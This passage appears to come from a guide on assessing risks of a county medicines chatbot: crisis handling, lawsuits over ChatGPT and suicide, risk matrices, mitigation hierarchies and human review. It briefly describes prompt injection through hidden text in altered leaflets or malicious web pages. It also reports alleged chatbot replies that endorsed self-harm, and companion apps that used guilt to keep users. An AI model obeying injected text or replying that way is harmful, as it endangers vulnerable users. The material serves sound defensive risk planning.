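| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion from the model. Two people described a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

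The researchers assigned people at random, so the trial is good evidence that these models didn't improve decisions on these tasks. It can't show that the models injured anyone, because the participants were acting out scenarios. The models are also old, and newer ones may generate better questions. Even so, the county can't use test questions its pharmacist wrote to judge how residents will fare, because a pharmacist knows which symptoms to mention.

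Evidence from real emergencies is mostly anecdotal. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports one man's allegation that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Even if the advice was bad, a court would have to decide whether he would have gone to a doctor in time without it.

### Crisis and dependence

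In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method could change the figures considerably. Clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

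The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic, since many people already have these problems and some turn to a chatbot because they are ill. For the county, though, the number of such users matters more than the cause of their illness. If 0.15% of its 200,000 yearly conversations included suicidal plans, a service meant for questions about medicines would have 300 such conversations a year. That is a rough guess, since OpenAI counted weekly users rather than conversations.

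Dependence develops more slowly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had used.

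The study doesn't prove that heavier chatbot use makes people lonelier, because participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have chatted more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. People are unlikely to treat a medicines chatbot as a companion, so the county rates dependence as a minor concern, but the operator of a companion app should put it near the top of the list.

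### *Raine v. OpenAI* and later cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists claims including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

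OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts he had had years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent for anyone under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. If ChatGPT did direct him to seek help more than 100 times, then directing people to help is a weak safeguard by itself.

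Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, count seven more product liability suits against OpenAI in November 2025. In February 2026, a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

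The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026. In the Lebanese family's suit, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations and then helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental illness. It has also filed suits for two adults who allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis.

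Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

The rulings so far are preliminary. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge declined to dismiss or pause a case about a murder-suicide while a similar one went ahead in state court, but that decided only where the case would proceed. A bigger question, which California's courts have yet to settle, is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as the company argues. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case about a different chatbot, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design features. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National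 Law Review, 2026) reports that the court also wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence, and the ruling doesn't bind California's courts.

Legal complaints are also poor evidence of whether a chatbot caused harm, because lawyers choose which messages to quote and nobody knows what the same person would have done without the chatbot. The conversations themselves are more useful, because the county can turn the ones that courts have made public into test cases regardless of who wins the lawsuit.

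The county is better placed with a register that records what it foresaw and what it did than with one that leaves out suicide. Lawyers will ask for internal safety evaluations in such cases, and some managers may wrongly conclude that it is safer not to write dangers down.

### California's companion chatbot law

California was already regulating part of this when most of the lawsuits were filed. SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or several other narrow purposes.

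As enacted, the law requires an operator to:

- tell users that they are chatting with AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring people at risk to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors
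- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The county's chatbot has no memory and little or no personality, so the law probably doesn't cover it. The county writes a crisis protocol anyway, but it wouldn't copy the law's reminder after three hours, because that is too long for a distressed 14-year-old to talk to software. The law's protections for minors also apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, so an operator that never asks users' ages has fewer duties. A count of referrals doesn't show whether anyone answered when those users called.

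### Weighing the mitigations

Stating the scope clearly takes little effort and should reduce honest mistakes. The county puts it in everyday words beside the text box, where people can read it without opening a separate page: "Ask about side effects, missed doses and mixing medicines. If someone has collapsed or can't breathe, call 911." Some people will still ignore it, so the software also has to check messages for signs of danger.

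Detection can be fairly imprecise here. Suppose 300 of the year's conversations involve suicidal plans, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise 270 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. That would be a terrible basis for calling the police, but if an alarm only puts a crisis number on the screen and offers a call, a false one takes a few seconds of the resident's time. The chatbot should still answer her ordinary question.

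Detection helps only if the model then responds well. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but OpenAI evaluated its own model. Transferring the user to a trained person is still the stronger safeguard. In the evening, the county's button connects to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, which takes calls and texts at all hours.

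Age checks are a harder choice. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, which seems right for a product built around emotional attachment. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour, and adults it mistakes for children can send a selfie to prove their age. These systems will misjudge some people, and some children will use a parent's account. The county decides against a check because a 15-year-old who has mixed alcohol with an antidepressant needs an answer more than most adults do. The chatbot instead asks the patient's age whenever the dose depends on it, and tells a child to phone poison control or fetch an adult.

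The county already limits the length of conversations, but Fang and colleagues' results don't show that this would prevent loneliness. A limit could seriously harm someone if it cut them off during a crisis, so when the software has detected danger, it keeps the page open and repeats the offer of a call.

A chatbot can also be designed not to encourage attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye, and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. The county's chatbot has no name or face, doesn't claim to care about anyone, and doesn't pressure people to stay when they say goodbye. Its replies should still be kind, because a colder manner might put off someone who is frightened.

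Staff need training and the time to use it. Government Communications describes a manager who is supposed to check an AI's scores for job applicants, finds them plausible, and changes none. Her training was optional, and she assumed that her employer wouldn't supply an unreliable tool. A nurse with six callers waiting could reason the same way about the chatbot. The county makes training compulsory, shows nurses the leaflet passage beside the chatbot's reply, and doesn't assess them on calls per hour. It also occasionally includes a wrong reply in practice calls to check whether anyone notices.

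General warnings probably achieve the least. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans about realistic failures of an imaginary chatbot (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). Participants widely knew that such systems make things up, but were often unaware of problems that come from how companies build and release them. Most people therefore learn nothing new from the warning "AI can make mistakes." A warning is more likely to work if it appears when it applies and includes an instruction, such as "This chatbot can't tell whether your father is bleeding. Call 911."

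### Does blocking a topic send people to worse help?

The simplest mitigation is to refuse every message that mentions suicide or overdose. Critics object that people keep looking after a refusal, and may next try a forum whose members encourage them.

There is decent evidence that people switch to another service when one restricts access. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) studied US states that required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that didn't comply rose by 48%. However, the study measured searches rather than harm, and people looking for pornography may behave differently from people in despair.

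Refusing to discuss suicide doesn't seem to protect anyone. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked. The questions came from people or questionnaires, though, not chatbots. Broad filters also block harmless requests. When McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, Gemini often declined even low-risk ones, such as requests for basic statistics.

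The best evidence that withholding something can help, even when people can get it elsewhere, comes from painkillers. In 1998 the UK limited how many paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets shops could sell in one pack. Anyone could still visit a second shop, but Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were 43% lower over the next 11 years than earlier trends implied. Small obstacles can save lives, perhaps because many suicidal crises pass. The comparison is imperfect because withholding a number on a screen differs from limiting tablet sales, and other laws and habits also changed over those years.

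These findings are compatible if the county follows the same rule it uses for questions about poisoning, so that the chatbot talks about suicide but never gives a fatal dose.

### A question about an overdose

A resident asks a chatbot, "how many of my sleeping pills would be too many". She may have taken two by mistake and be frightened, or she may be thinking of killing herself. The chatbot can't determine which, but it doesn't need to, because the first steps are the same in both cases.

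Software on the page shows 911, poison control and 988 before the model starts its reply. The reply doesn't give a number of tablets. It asks whether she has taken any, and tells her to call poison control now if she has, even if she feels well, or 911 if she is very drowsy or struggling to breathe. It then asks directly whether she is thinking of ending her life. If she says yes, or doesn't answer, it offers to connect her to 988 and suggests that she put the tablets out of reach or give them to someone else. If she has only lost count, she can get the help she needs from poison control, whose staff can ask about her weight and other medicines.

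The software also alerts the supervisor on duty, who calls 911 if the user writes that she has taken the tablets and gives an address. The county doesn't send police to look for people who have only described a feeling.

The county lists this entry under inappropriate use: "A resident in crisis turns to a medicines chatbot instead of a crisis line (cause), so the chatbot tells her a fatal amount or refuses without offering help (hazard), and the resident (person harmed) takes an overdose and dies or suffers organ damage (harm)." Next to it, the county records the residual risk that the resident may close the page and search elsewhere.

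## Rating and ranking the entries

The county's register now includes an overdose, a frozen screen, an altered leaflet, a poisoning and a suicide. Any of them could kill someone, but staff can't work on all of them at once. The county ranks them by estimating how bad each harm would be and how often it would happen.

Staff rate every entry before adding any new safeguards, because they couldn't compare an entry rated before its mitigation with one rated after. The Digital Transformation Agency calls the risk with only standard or existing controls in place "inherent risk". Staff rate each entry again once it has mitigations.

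### A severity scale based on injury

A county can borrow a severity scale from England's National Health Service (NHS). *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives an adapted version. Its lowest level is an injury that needs little or no treatment. A moderate injury needs professional care and adds 4 to 15 days to a hospital stay, a major one causes long-term disability, and the top level includes death.

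That level also covers harm to large numbers of patients, so one death and fifty deaths get the same rating. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends a scale, taken mostly from NIST, that puts loss of life one level below the top and keeps the top level for multiple severe effects. The county merges the two lowest NHS levels and splits the highest.

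| Level | Worst harm to a person |
|---|---|
| 1 | Injury or distress that needs little or no treatment |
| 2 | Injury or psychological harm that needs professional care |
| 3 | Lasting disability or long-term mental illness |
| 4 | One death |
| 5 | Several deaths from the same cause |

The county estimates each serious outcome of an event separately, because the same event can end in different ways. Taking too much acetaminophen, for example, may cause no harm, liver damage or death.

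### How often a wrong dose injures someone

Nobody has counted injuries from the county's chatbot, which hasn't launched. But staff can break the path from a question to an injury into steps, estimate each step and multiply:

- The chatbot has 200,000 conversations a year.
- 2% are about doses, which makes 4,000.
- The chatbot answers 0.5% of those wrongly, which makes 20.
- People act on 10% of the wrong answers, which makes 2.
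- 5% of those cases end in serious injury, which makes 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

Each percentage has to describe the cases left over from the step before. The 10% is the share of *wrong* answers that people act on. It may differ from the share of all answers that people act on, because people are more likely to question an absurd dose than a sensible one.

The county can count dose questions in its transcripts, and testing can measure the error rate. The last two figures are guesses because the hospital has no way to report back. The table shows the number of serious injuries a year if each guess is ten times too high or too low.

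| Share of wrong answers acted on | 0.5% injured | 5% injured | 50% injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The result ranges from one injury in a thousand years to ten a year, but the two guesses are unlikely to both be that far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, the 90% range for the result is about 0.004 to 2.6 injuries a year. That is still very wide, but the county now knows which two figures to investigate.

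### Attackers and poisoners

This arithmetic doesn't work for attacks, because attackers choose their input and adapt. If the county starts checking leaflets for hidden text, an attacker may try a former contractor's password instead, making the old estimate of the risk out of date.

The county instead asks what access and skill the person would need, who would want to do it, and what the worst credible result would be. It asks the same questions about malicious use.

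| | Altered leaflet | Question about poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A publisher's website | The public page |
| Skill | Enough to break into the site and hide text | None |
| Motive | Weak for most people, though a vandal might do it | Rare but strong |
| Worst credible result | Several deaths, because the text can affect everyone who asks about the drug | One death, though he might have found the information elsewhere |

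Khoo and colleagues similarly judge the likelihood of an attack by the access it requires and how easily someone could repeat it. In one of their worked examples, an AI research assistant searches the open web, where malicious pages could contain prompt injections. They rate the likelihood 5 out of 5 because the attack has worked in real cases and needs no access to the system. The county rates the likelihood 3 for its own chatbot, which reads only approved leaflets, because an attacker would first have to break into a publisher's site.

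That 3 is a judgement, and the county labels it as one in the register. Leaving the score blank would be worse, because the entry might then drop out of the ranking. Barrett and colleagues advise against ignoring a scenario just because nobody can measure its probability yet, especially if the result could be severe.

### Rating an outage

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) rates downtime by length, from negligible for less than an hour to catastrophic for more than 24 hours. It would therefore rate a grammar checker's weekend outage as catastrophic and a chatbot's ten-minute outage as negligible, even if a woman stopped breathing while her husband waited for the chatbot to reply.

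The county rates length together with what people lose in that time.

| Length | Nurse line open | Nurse line closed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Residents phone instead | Someone in an emergency may lose the minutes that matter |
| 4 hours | The phone queue grows | About 90 residents get no answer, and some guess |
| 3 days | About 690 extra calls need 69 hours of nurses' time | About 970 residents get no answer over three nights |

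Even the first few minutes of an outage are dangerous for people in an emergency, whereas people with routine questions are mostly at risk from longer outages. One scale for outage length therefore won't work for both groups.

The county can estimate the harm from the frozen screen the same way, by multiplying the numbers for each step. With one supplier, it expects about 26 hours a year when neither a chatbot nor a nurse is available, which affects about 600 conversations. Suppose 0.2% of those are emergencies, a quarter of the people in them keep waiting for a reply, and a tenth of those delays end in death or brain damage. That gives 0.03 cases a year, or about one every 33 years. These three proportions are guesses, as in the dose estimate.

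### The five-by-five matrix

Most organisations plot likelihood against severity on a grid called a risk matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes axes with three to eight bands each, which must cover every outcome people consider possible. Five by five is a common size. The county multiplies the two scores and calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 9 medium, 10 to 16 high, and 20 or more very high.

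| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: more than once a year | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: once in 1 to 10 years | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: once in 10 to 100 years | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: once in 100 to 1,000 years | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: less often | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The grid is quick to fill in and easy to explain to a county board, but it has two weaknesses. The estimate of 0.1 serious injuries a year falls on the line between likelihood 3 and 4, so a tiny change in one guess moves the score for lasting disability from 9 (medium) to 12 (high). The top likelihood band also has no upper limit, so a system that disables two people a year scores the same 15 as one that disables two hundred.

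Multiplying likelihood and severity scores is also a problem because the scores are ordinal. Like places in a race, they give an order but not the distance between positions. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that people multiply the numbers that stand for "high" and "moderate", though they would never multiply the words themselves.

Multiplying the levels can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step on either scale means ten times more. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 and ranks higher. But the first risk is a tenth as likely and a hundred times as severe, so it is ten times as large. Adding the levels would give the right order here, because each added step represents multiplying by ten. Krisper describes a method from the car industry that adds its scores in this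 way. Adding works for the county only if each severity level is about ten times as bad as the one below, and there is no objective way to decide how many disabilities are as bad as a death.

Weighting the scores doesn't remove the problem. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) examines a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6, with no explanation.

### Cox's argument and the reply

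Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse. In one example, as Krisper retells it, two fuel leaks are rated under a US military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

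Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when worse harms are always rarer. In the example, severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and the true risk is their product. A two-by-two grid counts anything above 0.5 as high, and it rates a risk medium if it is high on one axis and low on the other.

| | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
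| Harm A | 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| Harm B | 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The matrix puts A above B, although B is the larger risk. It ranks the smaller risk higher in every pair with one medium and one low rating, so choosing at random would give better results. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this kind of pattern to be common, because organisations work hardest to make their worst accidents rare.

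Better colouring helps only up to a point. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that lines of equal risk curve across the grid while the edges of the cells are straight, so some cells always contain risks both larger and smaller than those in neighbouring cells. Cox set three modest conditions, including that every red risk must be larger than every green one. For a three-colour grid of three by three or four by four, only one colouring meets all three conditions. Its whole bottom row is green, so even the worst catastrophe rates low if it falls in the rarest band.

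Defenders reply that real matrices do better than this. Vatanpour and colleagues tested one on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data in which the worse infections were indeed rarer. The matrix correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones, though risks in the low group varied by a factor of a thousand. The researchers produced the error Cox predicted only by adding invented data points. The test was fairly easy, because the real data included no high risks. The researchers conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. Julian Talbot (2018), who also defends matrices, accepts that they can mislead when their users are inexperienced or biased.

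Krisper would replace matrices with numerical estimates and simulations. The county's estimates would be guesses, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten. Filling in a matrix takes the same guesses but doesn't show how uncertain they are. The county therefore records its estimates and their ranges in the register, and uses the matrix only as a summary for the board.

### Three government schemes

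The toolkit from the UK government, the Australian guidance and Singapore's framework all rate likelihood and impact, but they combine them differently.

| | UK government | Digital Transformation Agency | Khoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact scale | Bands for downtime, money, staffing, complaints and reputation | Descriptions in words | Five points, which each organisation defines |
| Place for injury or death | No level for either | "Harm", without naming either | User safety is on the list of hazards, but injuries have no grades |
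| Combining the scores | Multiply them | Look them up in a matrix | Set a separate minimum for each |

The UK toolkit includes a question about whether a system could affect someone's physical or mental well-being, but its impact table doesn't cover injury. A team that answers yes has to decide for itself how a death compares with a loss of more than £1 million, which the table lists as catastrophic.

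The toolkit's likelihood scale also doesn't specify a time period. At a rate of 0.1 injuries a year, the chance of at least one injury is about 10% over one year, which is "unlikely" on the scale, and 63% over ten years, which is "likely". Everything under 5% is in the lowest band. Wall cites research that people tend to treat probabilities that small as zero, so a team could easily dismiss a 4% chance of a death.

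The Australian table has a separate row for access to services. An evening outage would probably count as minor in that row, because the barrier to access is short-term. The severe level involves most users losing access. Staff would have to record a death during the outage under the row for harm.

Singapore's framework sets separate minimum scores for impact and likelihood instead of multiplying the two. In the research assistant example, the company acts on a risk only if it scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which cuts 38 risks to 10. This saves work, but it would remove the county's altered leaflet, which has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 3. Another example sets both minimums at 3, which would keep the leaflet. The county could use this method safely only if it made an exception for any risk that might kill several people.

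### Limits that benefits can't outweigh

A ranking doesn't show whether even the top risk is small enough to accept. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these guideline figures for a person's chance of dying in a year:

- Above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
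- Below that limit, the risk is tolerable if the organisation has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable, though cheap improvements are still worth making.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that, under a 1949 court ruling, "reasonably practicable" requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. If a $30,000 safeguard prevented the county's 0.1 serious injuries a year, it would cost $300,000 per injury, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate when the injury is liver failure. Organisations usually follow established good practice, but a new technology may have none. They should then follow any practice that does apply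 and consider what more they could do.

These rules don't bind an American county, and HSE warns that the figures are guidelines that rarely decide a case; public concern often matters more. But the figures offer a firmer limit than the UK toolkit, whose most "eager" setting allows a high risk to people's well-being in return for exceptional benefits.

The average risk can be acceptable even when the risk to some people is not. Suppose the year's conversations concern 50,000 people and a fifth of the serious injuries from wrong doses are fatal. At 0.1 such injuries a year, that makes 0.02 deaths a year, or 0.4 in a million per person, which is broadly acceptable. If the danger falls entirely on 1,000 frail people, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying that year, which is tolerable but no longer broadly acceptable. At the top of the county's range, ten injuries a year, their chance rises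 to 1 in 500, far above the limit.

### Ranking the five entries

The suicide entry still needs an estimate. The county expects about 300 conversations a year that involve suicidal plans. If the chatbot handles 10% of them badly before any new safeguards, and 1% of those cases end in a death that a better reply would have prevented, the estimate is 0.3 deaths a year.

| Rank | Entry | Estimate | Likelihood × severity |
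|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inappropriate use: overdose in a crisis | 0.3 deaths a year | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 2 | Attack: altered leaflet | No rate, could kill several people | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| 3 | Fault: wrong maximum dose | 0.1 serious injuries a year, including 0.02 deaths | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 4 | Outage: frozen screen | 0.03 deaths or brain injuries a year | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 5 | Malicious use: poisoning | No rate, could kill one person | 2 × 4 = 8 |

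The fault and the outage have the same rating in the matrix, and the county ranks the fault first because it injures more people. It ranks poisoning last because the chatbot adds little to what a poisoner could learn elsewhere.

The ranking depends most on the judgement that a bad reply makes the difference in 1% of cases. If the share is only 0.1%, the estimate falls to 0.03 deaths a year and the suicide entry drops from first place to a tie with the outage. No one can measure this share directly, because no one knows what the same person would have done after a better reply. The leaflet's likelihood score matters almost as much. Raising it from 3 to 4 would put the attack first, and lowering it to 2 would put it fourth.

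HSE's limit is another reason for the county to keep the suicide entry at the top. If the 300 conversations come from 300 different people, the chatbot adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for each of them, which is ten times the limit for the public. With the lower guess of 0.1%, the risk is still at the limit. The county therefore treats this risk as unacceptable until it has a working mitigation, however useful the chatbot is to everyone else.

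## Choosing mitigations and writing the plan

For the overdose entry, the county could print a warning, train its nurses, have ordinary software show the crisis numbers, or not launch the chatbot. These options differ in how much they rely on someone paying attention at the right moment.

### The order of preference

Occupational safety has a standard order for choosing mitigations. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US workplace safety research institute NIOSH, puts eliminating the hazard first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls such as ventilation. Administrative controls, such as training and job rotation, come fourth, and protective equipment comes last. The first three need little effort from the people they protect, while protective equipment such as gloves works only if workers wear it properly every time.

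Product safety standards rank mitigations in an order similar to NIOSH's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts the product safety order to advanced AI and puts measures that act on a model's training data first. The county adapts NIOSH's order to its chatbot.

| Preference | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't use the system for the task | Reopen the evening nurse line instead of launching the chatbot |
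| 2 | Remove the dangerous function | Leave out prescription orders, pictures and memory between conversations |
| 3 | Constrain it by engineering | Have ordinary software calculate doses and show emergency numbers |
| 4 | Set procedures | Have the pharmacist approve changes to leaflets |
| 5 | Train and warn | Give nurses practice calls that include wrong replies |

Some measures belong lower on the list than they first appear to. The county's description rules out emergencies, but residents will ask about them anyway, so the exclusion works only as well as the software enforces it. Refusing every message about suicide isn't elimination either, because it removes only the reply and the resident is still in crisis.

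The upper levels also have drawbacks. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. To reduce risk, 15 had given their agents predetermined actions or restricted their output, eight had limited the agents' tools, and seven had people confirm or revise what the agent did. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". The study covers one company and didn't measure whether the controls worked.

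A county therefore starts at the top of the hierarchy of controls and moves down only when it can give a written reason, such as a cost grossly out of proportion to the harm prevented. It should do this before it builds anything, because NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution may be simplest and cheapest at the design stage but are hard to add to an existing process.

### Drawing the bow-tie

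The order doesn't show whether the measures cover every route to an injury. Engineers in the oil, chemical and aviation industries check this with a bow-tie diagram. *Creating BowTies* (2020), a guide from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, puts an undesirable but recoverable event in the middle, with causes on the left and possible injuries on the right. The team then adds measures on the left to prevent the event and measures on the right to prevent or limit the injuries, along with anything that could weaken each measure.

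The middle event is the "hazard" in the county's register. In the acetaminophen case, the hazard is a page showing a maximum of ten tablets when the limit is six.

| Side | Measure | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wrong figure appears | The resident picks the product and strength from a list | A new product isn't on the list |
| Before | Ordinary software calculates the daily total and blocks the reply if it is too high | The limit in its table is out of date |
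| After | The page asks the resident to compare the figure with the box | His mother has thrown the box away |
| After | The page gives the poison control number and says to call even if she feels well | He has no reason to think she has taken too much |

The last row is weak because the son trusts the wrong figure. A warning to call if his mother exceeded "the maximum above" would fail because it relies on that same figure. The whole right side is weak because the county can't contact him once he closes the page, so the county has to put most of its effort into the left. The right side is much stronger for an outage, since a static page and a nurse can still help after the model has stopped.

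*Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the industry bodies CCPS and EI, requires each barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" meets none of these requirements. The handbook also recommends giving each barrier an owner who tracks its condition. A bow-tie diagram doesn't find hazards, so the county draws one only for entries already in its register.

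### Trials of human review

Organisations often respond to concerns about AI by having a person check its output. This check is a procedure, which ranks fourth in the order of preference. Several trials have tested whether it works.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time can't fully explain the lower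 score.

The effect can be much larger. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong this often.

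Reviewers did better in two other settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A pathologist can look at the tissue, and a doctor remembers the consultation, so both can check the AI's output against something it didn't produce. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be harder to spot than mistakes.

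Reviewers can also miss dangerous errors even when review improves average results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered a total of 736 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

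Physicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have judged the sources more generously. The result still matters to the county, which planned to show nurses the leaflet passage beside each reply. In the acetaminophen case, that passage came from the wrong leaflet and would have made the wrong answer look well supported.

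### When review works

Besides enough time, a reviewer needs information that the AI didn't select. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to a system when its answers are harder to check, and that the system's explanations don't reliably help. The county therefore changes its procedure so that the nurse asks the caller for the name and strength on the box, opens the leaflet for that product herself, and only then reads the chatbot's reply.

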